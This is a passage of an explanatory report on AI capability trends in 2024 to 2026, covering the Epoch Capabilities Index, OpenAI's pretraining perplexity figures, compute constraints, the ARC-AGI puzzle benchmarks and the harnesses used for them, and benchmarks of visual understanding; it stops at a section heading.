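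The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows the effect across many tests. Epoch AI places all models on one scale by linking benchmarks through models tested on several of them. It found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before, and that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. In a separate analysis, it estimated a rise of 14 points a year since o1-preview, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

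The April 2024 date in the first analysis doesn't fit perfectly, since it falls five months before o1-preview. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI notes that no model since has led for even a third as long. That year lowers the growth rate measured before April 2024, so some of the measured acceleration probably comes from rivals catching up. The gap between 14 and 6 points is better evidence for reasoning, though companies also stopped putting their best work into models that don't reason.

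The rise has continued. The full version of o1 scored about 143 in December 2024, and by late 2026 the best score listed on Epoch AI's model pages, such as the one titled *GPT-5 mini*, was 173, an increase of about 16 points a year. The scale has no human reference point, so it doesn't show how far the leading model is from matching people.

Progress may also be faster than released models suggest. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed internal data at Anthropic in 2026. The review's main estimate is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that speeds up its own development). He concedes that the public models alone would suggest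 one jump and an otherwise unchanged rate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published version of the review, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

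### What OpenAI's perplexity figures add

Outsiders could only guess what had happened to pretraining itself until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that the whole industry should track these measurements, because most other techniques only make use of abilities that come from training a very large predictor.

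Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model that has read "I" gives "really" a probability of 10%, then gives "like" 50% and "chocolate" 5%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.00. Their average, 2.00, is the log-perplexity, which is also the pretraining loss. Perplexity is e raised to that number, about 7.4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

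OpenAI evaluates its base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further, on a fixed snapshot of its own code. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities OpenAI associates with each level. The two middle columns are calculated from the first.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
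| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Productive chains of reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Major gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open mathematics problems |

The first ChatGPT and a system that does new mathematics differ by ten percentage points in how often they guess the next token correctly. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have predicted these abilities from this score. He expects more to appear as the score rises from 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

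*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, leaving out an internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The simple scaling law predicts a fall of about 0.10 a year from GPT-4's level if effective compute grows tenfold a year and all of it goes into pretraining. Surprisingly, the models improved at about a quarter of that rate for three years and then at about one and a half times that rate.

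So the reports of 2024 had a real basis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the figures as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from the training after pretraining. The exception is GPT-4.5, which scored about the same as GPT-5.5, from 2026. Its large training run did produce a better predictor of text, but OpenAI then went back to base models that predicted worse. Before GPT-5 appeared, AI Futures Project guessed in *Making sense of OpenAI's models* that it would combine a base model of GPT-4.5's size with reasoning training. The figures suggest that OpenAI didn't combine a base model that strong with reasoning until 2026.

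The exact shape of the curve is uncertain, partly because loss per token depends on how a model's tokenizer divides text into tokens. If a file has a total loss of 273, a tokenizer that splits it into 300 tokens gives a loss of 0.91 per token, while one that splits it into 270 longer tokens gives 1.01 for equally good prediction. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz warns that the figures may not correct for this. The new tokenizer could therefore account for part of the apparent stall after GPT-4, but it came too early to explain the steep fall of 2026.

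Another possible distortion, the share of code in the training data, does affect 2026. Raschka mentions it as one of the dull choices that still bring gains. A model that has read more code will predict OpenAI's code better, but may not predict anything else better. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but reports that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small.

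Nobody has plotted these losses against training compute either, as Raschka would like. Without such a plot, the figures cannot be used to test the scaling law, since a steep fall over time could come from a bigger run, a better algorithm or both. OpenAI attributes the fall mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation by its own AI systems. It published the numbers to support a proposal for common limits on development, which looks more urgent if progress is accelerating.

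Perplexity also leaves out the main advance of 2024, chain-of-thought reasoning. Pachocki acknowledges, in caveats reproduced in Mint's *Explained*, that this reasoning raises capabilities drastically but does not lower perplexity at all. He also says that the lowest possible perplexity is unknown, and he expects small gains near it to bring larger leaps in ability.

### Room to grow until 2030, and Ord's case for slowing from 2027

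Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, close to DeepMind's earlier figure. They attribute this to yearly growth in compute per dollar by a factor of about 1.5, in spending by about 2.5, and in algorithmic efficiency by about 3, or 6 by some estimates. If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still increase effective compute about 4.5 times a year, and under the simple scaling law, loss would fall 7% a year instead of 11%.

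Epoch's study of scaling to 2030, published in August 2024, asked how large a training run could physically become. It estimated a range for each of four constraints:

| Constraint | Largest feasible run in 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power, with training spread over several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 5,000 to 250,000 |
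| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | 150,000 to 5 million |

Latency, the minimum time for each training step, grows with the size of the network, and past a certain point more chips don't shorten that time. Power and chips are the tightest limits. Epoch's central figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is what training compute would reach if the recent fourfold yearly growth continued.

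Ord, who has written a series of essays on AI and compute, questions how much the extra compute will help. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He argues that reinforcement learning is inefficient because a model may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether its final answer was right. From OpenAI's published charts, he estimated that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more test-time compute.

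Such increases were feasible at first because reinforcement learning started from very little compute. If it accounts for 1% of a model's training compute, scaling it up 10 times raises the total by 9%, 100 times roughly doubles the total, and 1,000 times makes the total eleven times as large. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, further gains depend on growth in total compute. Relying on test-time compute doesn't avoid this problem, because that compute is needed again for every answer.

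Epoch and Ord can both be right. A run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's may be possible in 2030, and the scaling law predicts that the extra compute alone would lower the loss by about 37%. The question is whether companies will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on that while the cheap gains from reasoning are running out. So far the evidence favours continued progress, because the index kept its pace through late 2026 and pretraining, which Ord's argument treats as the mature and expensive part, began to improve faster. This doesn't refute a forecast that starts in 2027, but that forecast now requires gains from both reasoning and pretraining to weaken at about the same time. Genewein and colleagues think the pace could hold until at least the end of the decade, but that the current paradigm could equally reach its natural limits by then.

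### A change within the paradigm

Whether reasoning models were a new paradigm depends on how narrowly one defines the old one.

If the paradigm is defined as ever-larger pretraining runs on human text, it changed in 2024. The main source of gains moved to a different kind of training, on a different signal, and a forecast that assumed GPT-5 would just be a bigger GPT-4 would have been wrong. DeepMind's definition covers any improvement in learning or search, so the paradigm didn't change under that definition. It also didn't change under the narrower definition of deep learning, because OpenAI trained o1 by adjusting the weights of a pretrained network.

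The turn to reasoning is best described as a change within deep learning. Reasoning training did not replace pretraining, because it works only on a model that has already learned a great deal from text. OpenAI says base models could not use chains of reasoning productively before GPT-4. Raschka likewise says that pretraining supplies the knowledge, later training lets the model draw on it, and the harness lets the model apply it. The same companies made the change within months, using the same kinds of chips, much as Alexander expects when a new method takes over where an old one stops.

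In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist Gary Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to code interpreters, verification programs and harnesses. He counts it as a success for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. He is probably right that a rising benchmark score doesn't show whether the neural network or the symbolic tools around it improved. But OpenAI's perplexity figures come from base models that predict code without tools or a harness, so whatever the measurement problems, a harness cannot have caused the fall in perplexity in 2026.

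The broad definition still held after 2024 partly because it predicted so little. Someone who believed in 2023 that learning and search would keep scaling could not have inferred that pretraining would stall at OpenAI for nearly three years, that reinforcement learning would fill the gap, or that pretraining would then recover.

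## Working out new rules: the ARC puzzles

Reasoning training brought its largest early gains in mathematics and programming. Human texts cover both subjects thoroughly, so a model can do well partly by recombining what it has read. In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed a test where recall would help much less. Every puzzle in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples. People solved most of the puzzles and deep learning systems failed almost all of them, so critics treated ARC as evidence that deep learning lacks something basic. By November 2026 the best model scored above 95% on all three versions of the test.

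### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a learner acquires new skills, which is close to sample efficiency but also accounts for what the learner already knew. By this definition, someone who masters an unfamiliar card game after 10 games is more intelligent than someone who needs 1,000, unless the quick learner had already spent years on a nearly identical game. A high score is therefore little evidence of intelligence until we know how much practice and built-in knowledge went into it.

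ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, similarly defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The definition in OpenAI's charter doesn't depend on how a system learned its skills.

Every test requires some prior knowledge, but ARC tries to limit how much of it matters. The puzzles draw on what psychologists call core knowledge, which includes the ideas that objects persist and that agents have goals, along with counting and basic geometry. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a review of 82 approaches to ARC, describes the aim as a "culture-fair" test on which people and machines can compete equally.

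### A puzzle with falling blocks

Here is a very easy puzzle in the ARC format. Each number stands for a colour, and 0 is the empty background.

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test

0 2 0     0 0 0      0 0 4     0 0 0      6 0 0
0 0 0  →  0 0 0      3 0 0  →  0 0 0      7 0 0  →  ?
0 0 0     0 2 0      0 0 0     3 0 4      0 0 1
```

Example 1 fits several rules. The coloured cell might move down two rows, the whole grid might flip upside down, or the cell might fall to the bottom. In example 2 the 3 starts in the middle row. A flip would leave it there, and a move of two rows would push it off the grid, so falling is the simplest rule that fits both examples. In the test, the 7 falls to the bottom, the 6 lands on top of it, and the 1 stays where it is:

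```
0 0 0
6 0 0
7 0 1
```

Neither example has two coloured cells in one column. People assume the blocks stack because they have watched objects fall all their lives. A program that copies every colour into the bottom row of its column would also reproduce both examples, but it would fail the test because it would put the 6 and the 7 in the same cell.

Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. The solver gets two attempts, and one of them must have every cell right. A full-size grid has 900 cells, so a model that gets each cell right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole grid right only 41% of the time on each attempt.

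### Three versions of the test

ARC-AGI-1, the original set, has 1,000 puzzles, most of which take one or two steps of reasoning. In the first public contest, in 2020, no deep learning entry scored above 1%, and GPT-3 scored 0% on the public puzzles. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% using a huge amount of test-time compute, at a cost of about $4,500 per puzzle according to Vahdati and colleagues. ARC Prize wrote in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3".

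ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format, but its puzzles combine more steps. The rules often depend on context. For example, the colour of a border might determine whether a shape rotates or disappears. The designers also chose puzzles that are harder to solve by trying huge numbers of simple rules.

ARC-AGI-3, released in full in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what each command does, what the goal is and how to reach it. Every level counts toward the score, and later levels build on mechanics from earlier ones.

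ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the tasks in each version. For ARC-AGI-2, this means that a panel of people solved every puzzle between them. Individually, the more than 400 test-takers scored 60% on average. On ARC-AGI-1, researchers at New York University found that an average online worker solved 77% of the public evaluation puzzles. So a model can score below the 100% human figure and still do better than most people.

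### How moves become a score

A player can finish an ARC-AGI-3 game quickly or by blundering about, so the score counts actions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

level score = (human actions ÷ system actions)², with a maximum of 1

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. The count includes only actions that change the game, not thinking. Later levels have more weight in the average.

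Suppose a game has three levels with weights of 1, 2 and 3:

| Level | Weight | Human actions | System actions | Level score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 50 | 36% |

The system gets no extra credit for beating the human on level 1. Its total is (1 × 100 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 36) ÷ 6, or 43%, even though it finished the whole game. Ordinary people lose points in the same way. OpenAI estimated from game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so a score of 50% on ARC-AGI-3 does not mean half the ability of a typical person.

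ARC Prize planned to stop a system once it had taken five times the human number of actions on a level. Finishing a level just before the cut-off earns (1/5)², or 4%, so a total below 4% means that the system did not finish some levels.

In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation studied 160 recordings of their games. Both models noticed what individual commands did but did not combine these observations into a correct theory of the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 discovered by its fourth step that one command rotated a container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about matching keys for the arcade game Breakout, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three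 systematic reasoning errors*.

### From 3% to over 90%, and from under 1% to 100%

The table shows how quickly the leading models improved. The standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare developers, gives a model a generic prompt and no tools. The last column gives the model's score on a harness with the developer's own context features, if ARC Prize published one separately.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, developer's features |
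| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spring 2025 | OpenAI o3 | about 3% | – | – |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% | 0.25% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
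| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of these figures come from ARC Prize's own results list. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the year's contest, gives the standard-harness scores for October and November. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard harness but trails it slightly with the developers' features.

### Why keeping old reasoning tripled a score

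GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes what the company's researchers found.

The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. On the next turn, the model could read only its past moves and some brief notes, so it lost any theory about the game that the notes left out. When this record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

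OpenAI kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn and summarized old history instead of deleting it, a method called compaction. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only about a sixth as much text because it no longer had to interpret the game again on every turn.

The weights were identical in both runs, so the network could already work out far more of the rules than its official score reflected. It lacked access to its own earlier conclusions, which simple software could provide. But that memory lasts only as long as the game, and the model keeps no new skill afterward.

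GPT-6 Astra's results fit this explanation. With the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum, and the run cost less because better reasoning let the model use fewer actions. With retained reasoning, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium to maximum. More reasoning on each turn seems to matter most when the model has to rebuild its understanding each time.

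A harness can also supply much of the problem-solving. In a test that ARC Prize ran with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness hand-crafted for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness contained a strategy for the first game, which didn't help with the second. OpenAI's two settings contain nothing about games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted this distinction in his reply. He rejects harnesses made for the benchmark but considers general settings fair if every customer can use them and testers report them along with the cost.

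Some harnesses fall between these two. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes Sarbloh, which converts the raw grid of numbers into a structured description built on core knowledge, such as objects, before the model reasons about it. On the same hardware and with the same open model, it scored 16.53, 13.7 times the score of an earlier contest leader. Sarbloh wasn't written for a single game, but its designers chose how to represent the grid for the model, which was a large part of the problem.

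But better harnesses don't explain all of the progress. On ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol had two months earlier. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing the mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the state of the game. Opus 4.7 had failed to do almost exactly this with the paint container.

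### The 2026 contest and how open systems work

ARC Prize also runs contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Entries must run on modest hardware with no internet access, so they cannot call a company's model, and the puzzles stay hidden. For ARC-AGI-2, each entry has at most twelve hours on four NVIDIA L4 chips to attempt 240 puzzles. The best entry of 2025, by a team called NVARC, scored 24.03%, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) set a target of 85% for 2026.

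Four teams passed it. When ARC Prize released the results on 4 December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen of the Fields Model Initiative, a nonprofit project in Vienna, was first with 91.25%, according to Faisal. Tufa Labs came second, and also won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. The Fields Model Initiative's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), reports that Chen finished 1.40 points behind Tufa Labs in that contest and 11.86 points ahead of the third-placed team. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

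Faisal attributes the year's gains to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation. Leading open systems of recent years combine a neural network with ordinary software in three main ways:

| Method | What the network does | What ordinary software does | What changes during the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test-time training | Predicts the answer grid | Searches for candidates and ranks them | Some of the weights |
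| Program checking | Reasons, then writes a program | Runs the program on the examples | Only the text and programs |
| World model in code | Writes a program that simulates the game | Compares predictions with past observations | The program and the record of moves |

The leading open system in 2024 and NVARC in 2025 both used **test-time training**. If a puzzle has four examples, the solver trains the network to predict each example's output from the other three. Rotating and reflecting the grids gives eight versions of each example, and swapping colours gives many more, so four examples become a small training set. Gradient descent usually adjusts only a small set of added weights, which is quicker than changing the whole network.

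A search program then uses the network to build candidate answers piece by piece, abandoning any whose probability drops below a cut-off. The solver reorients the puzzle in several ways and checks the probability the network assigns to each candidate in each orientation. A wrong answer may look plausible in one orientation but seldom in all of them. The solver submits the best two candidates. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system of the same design and compares the ranking step to looking at the problem from several perspectives.

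**Program checking** uses a computer to test a proposed rule exactly against the examples. In the falling-block puzzle, a program that flips the grid fails example 2, so the solver discards it. The program that copies every colour to the bottom row passes both examples and is still wrong, so passing the examples is good evidence that a program is correct, but not proof.

In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) measured what such methods contribute under the contest's limits. They took an open reasoning model with 27 billion weights and trained it further on 1,036 of its own correct solutions. During the test, they had the model make one long attempt at every puzzle before trying any a second time, and write a program after each answer. The score rose from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly because of the changes during the test. Their best result, 56.67%, came from a larger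 open model with a program-checking tool, but it was still far behind the winners.

**A world model in code** extends program checking to games. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), a language model writes its current theory of the game as a Python program. If the program predicts that a key will move a block one cell and the block moves two, the model has to revise the program. After every revision, the software replays earlier observations to check that the program still explains them. The agent can try out plans inside the program without using moves in the game. Tufa Labs won a mid-contest prize with The Duck, which ARC Prize (2026) describes as a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python. The winner of the contest's paper award, by Alexis Fox and colleagues, describes a related system that stores everything the model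 has seen and done and lets the model search this record with code.

These systems give some support to the case for combining networks with symbols, since without exact checks the network cannot reliably tell a good guess from a bad one. But the network still proposes the rule, a step nobody has been able to hand-code in general form, and test-time training is itself deep learning.

### Has a fundamental gap closed?

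In March 2026, Vahdati and colleagues wrote that all types of system scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, "indicating fundamental limitations in compositional generalization", which is the ability to combine known steps in new ways. But their own figures showed a smaller drop for the best models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on the first version and 68.8% on the second, a factor of 1.35. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% and 95.8%, a factor of 1.03.

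The claim was wrong if "fundamental" meant that deep learning could not solve such puzzles at all. The stronger replies are about how much the scores cost, how much experience the systems needed, and whether developers trained them for the test.

The reply about cost is now the weakest. In early 2026 Vahdati and colleagues estimated that even the most efficient frontier models cost 20 to 40 times as much as human effort on the same puzzles. But the price had already fallen within a year from $4,500 to about $12 per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the contest budget as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about $0.42 each, and Chen's system scored 91.25% in that contest. Neither price includes the cost of training the model beforehand.

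Human efficiency is a better objection because efficiency is central to Chollet's definition. Counting actions leaves out what a model learned in training, and researchers can get some idea of how much that matters by training networks from scratch on ARC puzzles alone. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes one such network, which has 75 million weights and took a little over four hours to train and test on one chip. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. A network of similar size scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, according to Faisal.

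So a small network without general pretraining scores far below the large models, which exceed 90%. For this reason, Vakde argues in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that ARC is still unsolved as a test of data efficiency, if we exclude language models and systems trained on masses of artificial puzzles. Nobody knows how many training examples an adult's years of ordinary life amount to, so these results cannot settle whether people or models learn more efficiently. They do show that the large models' success depends heavily on what they learned beforehand.

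The suspicion that developers train for the test is also reasonable. By late 2025, some models used the correct ARC code for colours in their reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it, which suggests that their developers had trained them on ARC data. When the company Poetiq raised the record on ARC-AGI-2, The Decoder commented that labs will optimise towards any target once somebody defines it and offers a reward, and that this "doesn't mean AI is thinking like a human".

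Chen's system cannot have memorised the answers to the contest puzzles, because ARC Prize keeps them hidden and runs the entries offline. But training on similar puzzles might have taught it the kinds of rule that ARC's designers like to use. Nguyen and Trinh tested how much such practice helps a small network that predicts grids directly. Extra training on 1,920 real puzzle records raised its average score from 28.96% to 31.72%, and none of the versions that also trained on artificial puzzles, up to 95,993 of them, did better. The network had already trained on millions of puzzle samples, so this shows only that further practice adds little, but it makes it hard to believe that practice alone explains the rise to 90%.

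ARC-AGI-3 gives developers less chance to practise, because the hidden games differ from the public ones and a player has to find the goal as well as the rule. Even so, a model came near 90% on it in less than six months, compared with about five years for ARC-AGI-1 and less than a year and a half for ARC-AGI-2. Companies had more compute each time and put more effort into reasoning and agents, so the difficulty of the tests is not the only reason the times differ.

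Critics cannot conclude much from the low scores at the start of each version, because ARC Prize deliberately chooses tasks that people can do and current models cannot. Each new version will therefore appear to reveal a gap, but developers have so far closed every gap they have worked on seriously. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. It will require systems to come up with new ideas, according to Faisal, and will move the test away from rules that a puzzle designer already knows.

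## Seeing what people see at a glance

Models receive ARC puzzles as grids of numbers, so a model can solve them without seeing anything. People learn much about their surroundings by sight. Most adults can judge from one photograph whether a car will fit between two others, or which person in a group is in charge. GPT-5 earned only four of ten points for visual processing in the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, and newer models still do far worse than people on visual questions like these.

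### What a picture implies

In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on 522 questions about things that photographs and silent video clips imply but do not show. The researchers work at Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations, and at Elorian, another AI company.

One photograph shows a stop sign and a storefront with a Wal-Mart sign above it. Asked whether the T in "Wal-Mart" would land on the stop sign if it fell straight down, GPT-6 Astra answered that it would, because the two are vertically aligned. The correct answer is no, because the T is not directly above the stop sign. The model seems to have treated alignment in the picture as alignment in space.

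| Domain | Sample question | People | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time and cause | What would this fish hit if it kept swimming the same way? | 97.0% | 58.2% |
| Space and physical fit | Would two more books fit on this shelf? | 94.9% | 53.6% |
| Social understanding | Whom will the ice cream stand serve next? | 89.1% | 46.1% |
| Context and patterns | Would the falling T land on the stop sign? | 89.2% | 55.6% |

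Twenty annotators answered in their own words, as the models did. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every point on a checklist for that question. People scored 93.1% overall, GPT-6 Astra 53.6% at its highest reasoning effort, and the median model 30.9%. By late October 2026, Scale Labs listed Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4%, slightly ahead of Astra, but each score has a margin of error of about four points.

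The models relied on the pictures. Astra scored 6.6% without them, mostly by guessing on questions with two possible answers. Claude Opus 5 graded the answers against the reference answers. When Guo and colleagues had models from OpenAI and Google regrade the answers from five of the tested models, the ranking stayed the same.

The human score is high partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and three rounds of reviewers kept only those on which they all agreed. Some reference answers are still debatable. When asked what had caused a pile of debris, Astra said an earthquake, and the grader marked this wrong because the picture does not show the cause. Guo and colleagues treat the questions about people's thoughts and feelings as a measure of agreement with the annotators. But the twenty people were graded against the same reference answers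 and still scored almost 40 points more than Astra, so disputed answers probably explain only a small part of the gap.

Guo and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5 assign a cause to each of 8,573 wrong answers. It attributed 53% to perception, such as misjudging size or which way something faces, and 41% to missing or misreading what the scene implied. Faulty reasoning from correct observations accounted for only 5%. The split between the two large groups is less reliable than the scores, because Claude Opus 5 had only the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, not the picture.

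### Sixteen right answers in a row

A model that reads a picture correctly once may misread it on the next try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, measures how often this happens on elementary tasks. It has 544 prompts, some with pictures and some text-only, in 136 families of four closely related prompts. In one prompt, the model must count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

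The usual score is the share of single attempts that succeed. The stricter score, which Kelly and colleagues call family pass^4, requires a model to answer all four prompts in a family correctly in all four repeats, for a total of 16 correct answers.

Suppose a model answers 97% of prompts correctly and its mistakes are independent. Its chance of answering one prompt correctly four times in a row is 0.97⁴, or 89%, and its chance of getting all 16 answers in a family right is 0.97¹⁶, or 61%.

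| Single tries that succeed | One prompt, four times in a row | Whole family, 16 answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 96% | 85% |
| 97% | 89% | 61% |
| 90% | 66% | 19% |

The top five of the 18 models scored between 96% and 98% on single tries, and each had at least one right answer in every family. On the stricter measure, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. At the low end, one model scored 18.6%.

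If 3% of answers are wrong, a family of 16 has 0.48 wrong answers on average. If those mistakes were independent, about 61% of families would have none. The leaders' average is much better than that, so their mistakes must cluster in particular weak spots. If only 14.2% of families contain any mistakes, those families contain about 3.4 each.

Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the remaining wrong answers came from visual perception, and that extra reasoning before answering helped far less with perception than with text and symbolic tasks. A model can check a sum by working through it again, but if it has misread a picture, more reasoning may just build on the mistake.

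The way the prompts were selected makes the models look worse. Each family started from a seed prompt that at least one of five models had answered wrongly at least once in four tries in May or June 2026, so the test concentrates on weaknesses that models had then. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the test over the following six months and invites the public to submit everyday questions that models still get wrong. The standard for people is also lower than the standard for the models. Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that a majority of people can do, but most people might not do them 16 times without a mistake.

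### How a picture becomes tokens

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, so software must first turn a picture into tokens. Developers of the leading models do not publish their full designs, but the standard published method works like this.

Suppose the picture is 1,024 pixels wide and 1,024 high. The software cuts it into 64 × 64, or 4,096, patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a patch is a list of 768 numbers. The network multiplies this list by a matrix of learned weights to get a vector, and adds information about the patch's position in the picture.

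A neural network called a vision encoder then lets the patches exchange information, so the vector for a patch of wheel can reflect the car around it. To save compute, many systems merge each block of four neighbouring patches into one. This leaves 1,024 tokens, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. A final layer converts them into the same kind of vectors the model uses for words, and the model processes them along with the question.

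Detail can disappear before any of this starts, when the software shrinks a large picture. If it reduces a photograph from 4,096 pixels wide to 1,024, a 20-pixel gap between two books shrinks to five pixels. That is less than a sixth of the width covered by one token, which also has to represent everything else in its square.

Merging patches doesn't have to destroy detail. A square of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and the vectors in large models have thousands of numbers, so one token could in principle keep nearly all of them. What it does keep depends on the encoder's training. Developers have often trained encoders to match pictures with their captions, and captions such as "a man waiting for a bus" rarely include details like which way the man is facing or how far he is from the kerb. In 2024, Shengbang Tong and colleagues collected pairs of pictures that look plainly different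 to people but that a widely used encoder of this type turned into nearly identical vectors. They built a test called MMVP from these pairs, and the leading models of the time did badly on it.

Models can lose more information with video. For models that could not take in a video file directly, Guo and colleagues extracted two frames a second, up to a maximum of 500. From the longest clip, which lasts 28 minutes, these models received about one frame every 3.4 seconds and could miss a brief gesture. Astra's score on the video questions rose from 33.8% with 10 frames to 45.3% with 100 and 51.7% with 500. The other three models in this comparison gained less, and two of them did best with fewer than 500 frames.

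### What a closer look repairs

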